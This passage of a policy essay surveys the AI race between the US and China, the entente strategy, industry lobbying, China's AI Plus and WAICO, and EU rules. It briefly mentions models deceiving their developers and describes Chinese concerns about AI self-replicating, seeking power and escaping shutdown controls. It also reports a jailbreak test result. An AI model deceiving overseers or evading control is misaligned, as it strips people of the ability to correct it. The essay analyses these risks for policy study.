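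In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* added evidence about how carefully Chinese developers work. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured how easily a user can get harmful help from a model, and it provides little evidence about whether either country's developers could control a system much more capable than themselves.

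The worry about unchecked power also applies within democracies. An American president or a company with obedient robot forces would escape the same restraints. Amodei has come to accept this, writing in 2026 that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies. He also asked for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. A democracy that builds AGI without such limits might not remain a democracy, so the case for democracies reaching AGI first depends partly on their domestic laws.

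### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits AI could bring. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described these as advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace and meaning. But *Machines of Loving Grace* also contains a plan for achieving them, the "entente strategy", which Amodei credits to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, but would face a coalition with a superior, AI-equipped military if they refused.

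In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei treated this as a question of chips. He wrote that building the AI he expected would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that several American companies were certain to have both. If China also got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. Amodei did not expect the two sides to stay balanced, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and has the larger industrial base. Without the chips, China would fall behind and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Amodei saw "at least the possibility" that the leaders could then make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI.

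He also answered the objection that China could smuggle the chips it needed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and some had probably been smuggled. But he thought China would need chips on the scale of $100 billion, and that much trade would be much harder to hide.

By June 2026 the entente had become a proposed coalition that would share chips, safety rules and defence among its members and admit countries that met its standards. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against racing to AGI, had already attacked the original idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* is milder. It agrees with Amodei about the scale of the problem and accepts coordination among democracies as a start, but argues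 that people exposed to a worldwide danger should help write the rules, whereas the entente offers China terms that others have already settled.

OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan contained little of this argument. The company told the White House that the right policies would ensure that American-led, democratic AI "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", in a passage that Transformer quotes. It gave competition with China as the reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data. Anthropic's submission that month was closer to Amodei's essays. In it, the company asked for tighter chip controls and government testing of powerful models for national security risks.

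### The lead as a safety budget

Many people who fear loss of control are drawn to the companies' case by the further claim that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. A developer close to superintelligence that found its models were deceiving it would need to stop and fix the problem, which it could do if no rival were close behind. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He imagines a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of compute from making models stronger to making them trustworthy. He expects that the United States would race on regardless if its lead were two months, but would have time to be careful if it were two years.

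Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that a country needs a lead to protect itself from the dangers of its own AI. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies will feel pressure to skip precautions and governments will be reluctant to require them.

Suppose, for example, that the necessary safety work takes nine months, and that the leading American company stops improving its models while it does the work. If China is two years behind, the company finishes with 15 months of its lead left. If China is six months behind, it catches up with three months of work still to do, and the company must either carry on with a system it doesn't trust or let China pass.

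If the leading American company pauses and a second is three weeks behind, the second takes the lead in the fourth week, even if China is two years away. A developer can therefore keep its lead only if its pause is shorter than the gap to the nearest competitor that will not pause too, and in 2025 that competitor was probably American. Amodei expected several American companies to have the chips they needed, and Sacks described five of them constantly overtaking one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, goes further in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writing that the real race to AGI is among mainly American companies, "run against each other".

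A rule that made every American developer pause at the same point would restore the six-month margin over China. That would still be three months too short in this example, but much better than three weeks. So anyone who defends racing because a lead allows time for safety work has a reason to want binding rules at home, since without them the companies will use up the national lead competing with each other.

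How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose the United States expects AGI in 30 months and China in 36. If chip controls delay China to month 42, the lead doubles to a year and American researchers lose no preparation time. If American companies rush and finish in month 24, the lead is also a year, but researchers have six months less to prepare. If China then speeds up in response and finishes in month 30, the lead is back to six months and everyone has six months less to prepare. The safety argument therefore supports chip controls much more strongly than haste, unless the controls provoke China into a larger effort.

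Aschenbrenner also wants to use the lead both to dominate China militarily and to make time for safety work, and these aims compete. If military dominance takes a year's lead, a country that is a year ahead and spends six months on safety no longer has enough. He hopes to avoid this problem by offering China a share of the benefits, once it is clearly losing, in return for accepting limits on dangerous weapons. But he notes in a footnote that whoever is behind at that stage would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before it was too late. A large lead could therefore make that stage more dangerous.

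There is little sign that the American lead grew after Amodei wrote. In January 2025 he estimated it at seven to ten months for V3. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead, though it also cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation would explain how a laboratory with few chips stays close, since it can benefit from others' discoveries without having to make them itself. If that is right, withholding chips will not be enough to produce a two-year lead, and Anthropic asks for action against distillation as well.

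### An industry that disagrees about the remedy

American industry leaders and policymakers agreed in September 2025 that the country must win the race with China, but on little else, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported from a conference in Washington. They disagreed most sharply over chip sales to China. When the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Amodei compared the idea to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

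Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Phenomenal World (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally persuaded Trump to lift the ban on the weaker H20 chip by arguing that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to do without them. A trade body representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stronger controls.

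Each company's position serves its commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from chips sold in China, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the models that Chinese laboratories train on Nvidia's. Their opposing interests don't show which company is right.

In February 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, in a post announcing new company principles that dropped an earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons. They named no date for AGI and proposed no strategy for denying it to China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win, which is close to Sacks's view. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July that superintelligence was in sight, but he cast other companies as the opponents. He said they wanted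 to direct it centrally towards automating work, while Meta would give everyone a personal version.

Anthropic now has doubts about the word "race", which its 2026 paper says wrongly suggests a finish line. The paper describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It still ranks capability first.

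### Whose interest the story serves

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, argues that technology companies have used the race with China to get what they wanted from Washington. It traces who made the China argument and when, and compares this with what each speaker was asking for, such as export controls, military contracts or lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote Transformer's history of the race story, which draws on the study and gives many of its cases.

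Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned that China would win unless the Pentagon spent more. Both won large contracts in the same period, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and told voters that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran similar advertisements in 2025. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain "global AI superiority". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays. It came to manage more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

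The best-known finding is that OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. This suggests that OpenAI used the rivalry to promote its own interests, but any company writing to an administration that wanted to beat China had reason to use the administration's language. The copyright request is stronger evidence, because OpenAI wanted to train on protected works anyway and used the rivalry to present this commercial goal as a matter of national security. It is harder to say how much any of this changed policy, because some officials already feared China.

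Rendall and colleagues see a familiar pattern, in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerate a foreign threat. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* observes that Washington's policy of adopting AI widely, removing obstacles to new infrastructure and holding China back was in line with the industry's lobbying. The critics have ties to AI companies too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million, though this seems to have done little to soften Transformer's coverage.

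AI companies stand to profit from the claim that AGI is near and that a few months matter, but the claim could still be true. The people best placed to notice will mostly work at those companies. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, applies this reasoning to a later warning from Anthropic. He would take the warning seriously without letting it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

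One way to test the companies' sincerity is to see whether they ask for rules that would restrict them. Sam Altman's offer to the Senate in May 2025 was modest. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a condition that rules out most of what a safety law might need to do. Anthropic went further, supporting laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei asked for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and for the government to have the power to block a release.

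Unlike chip controls on China, such a law would apply to Anthropic's own products. It would apply equally to its American competitors, so Anthropic would not fall behind them by complying, and a large firm can bear the cost of testing more easily than a small one. Amodei's safety argument still supports the law he requested, because it could stop the rival three weeks behind. But he requested it about 17 months after the DeepSeek essay. In 2025 he thought binding rules were premature because lawmakers might target the wrong risks, and he asked mainly for transparency at home, while already seeking much stronger measures against China.

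## China's case: apply AI widely and govern it jointly

On January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House, China's vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, took questions at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said China was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and improve its people's lives, and would not "engage in excessive international competition". *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, includes his comparison of AI development to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe pressing the accelerator without knowing the brakes work. He called disorderly competition between countries a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore.

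Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, uses "unrestrained" where the official translation uses "excessive". In both versions, Ding objected to a way of competing but did not promise that China would stay out of the competition.

The Chinese government set out the rest of its position over the next seven months. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and expects AI to make the country richer and easier to govern once people use it everywhere. In its view, China therefore has to spread AI through its economy quickly, make its own chips so that no foreign government can interrupt the process, and keep the technology under control. It also wants other countries to build on Chinese models and to write the rules together, with the United Nations at the centre. Much of this resembles David Sacks's idea of winning through adoption, and AGI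 plays an equally small part in both.

### Growth, chips and the state

Xi Jinping made this argument to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on April 25, 2025, at its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that China had abundant data, an unmatched industrial system and an enormous market, and should be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI", which is hard to reconcile with Ding's modesty at Davos. To achieve that superiority, he said, China had to master core technologies, including high-end chips and the basic software that runs on them.

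Self-reliance matters more to a government that wants AI used everywhere. Losing access to foreign chips may delay a laboratory's next model, but it is a much bigger problem for a country whose hospitals and power grid depend on them. Washington had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip that same month, showing how quickly its rules could change. The worry predates the chip controls. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, traces it to American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, after which Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Her account appears in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection by four specialists on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

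In August 2025 the government turned Xi's remarks into instructions for every ministry and province. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, names six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Officials are to use AI to design products, breed crops, tutor pupils and help doctors make diagnoses. They are also to steer innovation towards work that creates jobs, to soften AI's effect on employment.

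In governance, the State Council wants AI to help run cities, process paperwork and warn of disasters. It also wants AI for policing, managing what happens online and "maintaining and shaping national security". Chinese leaders expect one benefit of AI to be a government that can see more and respond faster, though critics of China's surveillance would describe these plans very differently.

### What the 70% and 90% targets count

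The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. English-language accounts often read the percentages more broadly, as a share of the economy, as in the title of Singer's *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025). By 2035 China is to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

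The State Council does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households, firms or new sales. If it refers to firms, China would meet its 2030 target if 90% of them used an AI agent, even if they used it only to answer customers' emails and produced hardly any more than before. If officials counted phones and cars instead, much of the progress would come from people replacing their old ones. The targets show the direction of government policy, but China could meet them without the economic transformation the policy aims for.

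Singer expected that transformation to fall short. AI Plus takes its name and method from Internet Plus, a mid-2010s campaign in which Beijing signalled its goals and local governments and private investors funded many projects, some of which succeeded. But mobile payments and food delivery already worked when investors backed them heavily. Adapting AI to a hospital's medical routines and regulations takes months or years of development, and Chinese venture capital had become scarce by 2025.

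The results are mixed. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If officials are still counting the same industries, China has passed the 1 trillion yuan target that its 2017 plan set for 2030. But that figure measures what AI companies sell, and customers in China have been slow to start paying for AI. Graylin and colleagues report that text assistants earn little there and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad.

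Ran Guo, another of the four, asked people in health care what was holding them back. They told her that AI saves money without bringing in new revenue, and that companies should not expect public insurance to reimburse AI products as a separate category. A company has to prove that its product lowers the system's total costs, for instance by preventing missed diagnoses. The White House also described health care as slow to adopt AI, so the problem may have more to do with hospitals than with China.

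### Open models as a means of influence

The State Council also wants "internationally influential open-source projects", and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. Open-weight models suit a country that is short of chips, because developers elsewhere run the models on their own hardware, find their faults and build products on them. At home, small firms get capable AI cheaply, which helps adoption.

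Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, argues that because there are few cheap, open American alternatives, Chinese models offer a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The White House values American open models for much the same reason. Schaefer's comments, like Arcesati's, appear in *Forum*, a set of specialists' responses that DigiChina published after the 2026 conference.

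However, an open model makes a country less dependent on its supplier than chips do. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them if relations with Beijing worsen, whereas a country that needs new chips every few years has to stay on good terms with its supplier. China's influence has to come from things other than the weights, such as updates, tools, engineers' habits and Chinese chips designed to run the model well.

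China's commitment to openness may also have limits. In July 2026, as Graylin and colleagues note, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. The heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressured them to close their weights. New export controls on AI did follow, but *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, concluded in October that they were "not the end of open weight".

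### Safety under the state's control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), and Chinese policy rarely separates the two. An AI system that spreads forbidden political content, leaks data or stops obeying its operators threatens order, which the Party is responsible for keeping.

China's strictest rules come from this concern. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Loke describes the 2023 measures as a system of checks before and after release, aimed mainly at prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. The State Council told regulators to apply the measures lightly, and strong models continued to appear. AI Plus calls for improving the assessment and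 registration system.

China therefore already required a check before release when the White House asked American developers to volunteer for one in June 2026. The Chinese check was designed mainly to censor political content, and a model that refuses every question about the Tiananmen massacre could still help someone design a pathogen. But the authorities have the legal power and the officials to stop a release, and they could add other tests to the existing system.

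The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an official guide published on September 15, 2025, suggests what those tests might cover. It came from a standards committee and a computer emergency centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, with help from researchers and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework lists nearly thirty risks. It is voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that regulators are to grade risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to how an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

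The framework addresses loss of control more directly than America's Action Plan of the same summer. It raises the possibility that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, with a risk of it "vying with humanity for control" (translation quoted by Jiang in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, 2025). It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to install "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

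These remedies would work on a system that sits in one company's data centre and does not resist, but they would do little about an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is the case the framework describes. They also fit badly with the open-weight policy, because a developer cannot switch off a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. The framework does warn that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes assessing open models' flaws more carefully, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying".

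Loss of control over AI was not among the Chinese government's main concerns in 2025. When Premier Li Qiang spoke about AI's risks in Shanghai that July, his examples were machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but was unlikely soon. But Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo in April, warned in July that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

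In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that covered testing their models for dangers and being more open about them. Two months later, at the Paris summit, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, a network that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The companies' commitments have produced little that outsiders can check, since by Anthropic's count most leading Chinese laboratories had published no safety evaluations as of 2025. Alvin Wang Graylin found in 2026 that the laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules. Several people told him that American chip controls made things worse, because a company short of compute will test less thoroughly. That is plausible, but companies that want chips also have an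 interest in saying so.

The official language became stronger in July 2026, when Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must remain "always under human control". Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy in Berlin, says the speech was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, since a Party journal had just defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement.

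Two visitors to the conference came away with different impressions. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as control of information, and he thinks proposals about loss of control will make no progress in Beijing. Paul Triolo, who had also attended the year before, found that thinking had changed a great deal and described a growing network of laboratories and institutes able to test advanced models. Both could be right, because Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing the researchers who advise them. News in September supported Triolo's account. Concordia AI reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that the standards committee had issued a third version of its framework.

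### One term for two ideas

People who read Chinese policy in translation may see "AGI" where the Chinese writer meant general-purpose AI. The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general-purpose or universal, as opposed to *zhuanyong*, designed for a specific use. A chatbot that can write, translate and program is *tongyong* in this sense, but Chinese writers also use the full term to translate "artificial general intelligence".

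Even specialists mix the two senses. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper on global governance from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba, describes AI as moving from special-purpose to general-purpose, then in the same sentence treats this as the leap from weak AI to "strong AI", with *tongyong rengong zhineng* in brackets as a synonym. ChatGPT could fit the first description, but "strong AI" here means something close to a human mind.

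The difference matters most in short official statements. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, a Politburo meeting called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If the term is translated as "AGI", the Politburo seems to share OpenAI's goal, whereas "general-purpose AI" suggests it had only taken notice of chatbots. The statement was too brief to show which meaning was intended. Longer documents usually contain better clues, such as whether they discuss matching human abilities or, like AI Plus, list industries.

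### The developers who want AGI

Some Chinese developers have said openly that they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal, and that it might take two, five or ten years but would come in his lifetime. He wanted Chinese companies to contribute original ideas after years of relying on other people's. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first goal. In September he said that AGI was now certain but only a starting point, and that the final aim was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

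Wu's forecast resembles those made in San Francisco. But Liang and Wu spoke as a researcher and a businessman with a technology to build, and neither argued in these statements, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner do, that their own side must get there first.

In 2025, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) were the only Chinese AI start-ups that openly professed an interest in AGI, according to Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. Qian studied "Way to AGI", an online community that claims 8 million members, and found that only two of its hundreds of documents discussed AGI as a concept. Most of the rest were about using AI to make money. She concludes that hobbyists associate the term with Silicon Valley glamour and quick profit. By 2026 more laboratories used the term, but Graylin and colleagues report that they meant AI "smart enough to do human work" and regarded it as one long-term goal among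 several.

AI that can do human work is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, so China's technical ambition may differ less from OpenAI's than the tone suggests. Whether Beijing privately shares the goal of building AGI is disputed.

### A public good and a bid for influence

On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "global dominance", Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a framework most could accept.

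The same conference issued the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists define a public good as something everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse. An open-weight model comes fairly close to this, but chips and electricity do not. The plan asks leading countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure, training and data, and calls for removing "technology barriers", which would presumably include American export controls.

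Under the plan, joint governance means common standards, shared information about risks and a voice for every state, with the UN as "the main channel". One of its thirteen points is about safety, and none would limit how powerful a model a country may build. The emphasis on national sovereignty leaves each government free to regulate as it likes. Ding had praised the UN's record on nuclear safety, but the plan has no equivalent of the inspections that nuclear agreements rely on.

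Many foreign specialists regard the programme as a bid for influence. Schaefer calls the AI race "a decade-long play" over whose technology the developing world uses and who sets the rules. She thinks China intends the new organisation to compete with the United States over governance and to move poorer countries onto Chinese AI.

Chinese officials reply that these countries asked for help and that existing arrangements exclude them. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as an answer to the "call of the Global South" and as multilateralism in practice. Xi has warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries miss out on AI. A scholarly article from Tsinghua University, published by China Daily (2025), concedes more to the critics. It accepts that countries are competing to define AI's risks and welcomes the competition, arguing that rival systems can act as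 "competitive governance laboratories" in which countries show what their approaches can do and learn from one another.

The official reply doesn't refute the charge, because a country can gain influence by giving others something they need. Washington also offers AI to win over foreign countries, and is more open about the motive. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that China's offer will matter to leaders of countries without a frontier laboratory, which is nearly every country. She also doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its politics, and finds it hard to imagine the government supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

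After Li's speech, little happened in public for months. Xi raised the idea again in the autumn of 2025, but details were still sparse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil are among the reported founders, but no major Western democracy joined. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

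The day after the founding, Xi announced what China would contribute to developing countries over five years. China would provide 5,000 training places, AI centres run with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten on average for each developing country.

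The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. But less than two weeks before, the UN had held its own first global dialogue on AI in Geneva, where Guterres promoted a fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable compute. WAICO's programme overlaps heavily with that fund. Graylin thinks China intends to create a rival institution, but that its proposed work would complement the UN's. He advises Western governments to send observers. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology have mostly disappointed. She thinks this offer is better than most, and is waiting for a broader range of countries to sign.

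## The case of Europe, Britain and other states: keep a place of their own

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model and no prospect of matching American or Chinese compute. They will still use AI in hospitals, armies and tax offices, so their governments have to decide how much of it to buy from abroad. Buying everything from the United States or China is cheap and gets a country better models than it could make. But the supplier can then raise prices, attach conditions or cut off access, as Washington did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

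The alternative is to build enough at home to avoid relying entirely on foreign suppliers, which does not require the world's best model. A country with its own data centres and a decent open-weight model could keep its hospitals running through a dispute, which would strengthen its position when negotiating with suppliers. Such independence is always partial, though. A French company can run a French model in a French data centre and still need Nvidia's chips.

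### The Paris declaration

The positions diverged visibly at the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate shift from safety to "action", meaning adoption. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investors and announced commitments worth €109 billion. He told investors that France had nuclear power to spare, and answered Trump's call to drill with "plug baby, plug".

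The summit's declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. Its signatories wanted wider access for poorer countries, good effects on jobs, less environmental harm and more cooperation on governance. They agreed to set up a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study the labour market, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. CSIS counts 61 signatories, including regional blocs, compared with 29 at Bletchley. China, India and the European Union all signed.

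The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The American government gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette noted, but CSIS reports that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President Vance's speech at the summit had already made its view of regulation clear. Britain, by contrast, wanted more from the text. A government spokesperson, quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, said Britain agreed with much of it but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the challenge AI poses to national security. A government source denied that Britain was trying to please Washington.

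Observers disagreed about what the British refusal meant. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested it could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised it in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain's stated reason was accurate, because safety had almost vanished from the official documents. But a government that wanted stronger commitments could have signed a weak text and asked for more, as Britain did that day with separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

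The list of signatories is also a poor guide to who wanted restraint. China gave up nothing by signing, and some of the declaration's harshest critics were people who thought AI was becoming dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to AGI, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### What Europe is trying to buy

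Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". Two months later the Commission, the EU's executive, published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which opens by claiming that the global race is "far from over". The Commission wants Europe to become more competitive while protecting its democratic values and cultural diversity. It sees a single set of safety rules as an advantage because people adopt technology they trust.

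The Commission admits that Europe is far behind. Only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI as of 2024. Europe has less data-centre capacity than the United States or China and relies heavily on foreign cloud infrastructure, which the Commission calls an economic security risk. Getting permission to build a data centre often takes more than four years. The Commission wants to at least triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and to favour European suppliers when governments buy critical technology.

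About €150 billion of the headline €200 billion of investment is a pledge by more than 60 companies and investors. The other €50 billion comes through InvestAI, the Commission's initiative, and includes €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories". Each would have more than 100,000 advanced processors, about four times as many as the best of the existing public "AI factories". The EU and its members are spending €10 billion on the AI factories between 2021 and 2027.

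Five gigafactories would hold roughly 500,000 processors, well short of the millions that Amodei thought AGI would take. So the Commission would be paying for the ability to train a good model in Europe if Europeans ever needed one, and for engineers who know how, rather than for a lead in the race to AGI.

The gigafactories would also run mostly on American-designed chips, at least at first. The Commission hopes the gigafactories will encourage European chip design. But its project to develop processors for European supercomputers has a budget of €240 million, just over one percent of what it wants for the gigafactories.

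The Commission mentions AGI by name, unlike the White House's Action Plan that summer. It expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", which it describes as matching human capabilities on complex and diverse tasks. The Commission gives this as a reason to build gigafactories, but does not discuss what Europe would do if someone else built AGI first.

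### Duties for the most advanced models

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts two main kinds of duty on AI companies. Its rules for "high-risk" systems depend on how people use AI, for instance to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to developers such as OpenAI and Google, however customers use the models.

The duties for general-purpose AI began to apply on August 2, 2025. All developers they cover must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one, and assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

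The Act leaves open how a company should do this, so 13 independent experts wrote a code of practice, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. One that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

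For the first year, the Commission could not penalize anyone. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

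### Did Europe abandon precaution or delay it?

In July 2026, weeks before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the date for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, a year more than before. The lawmakers say they postponed the rules because the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities meant to check compliance. They also say the changes do not lower protection.

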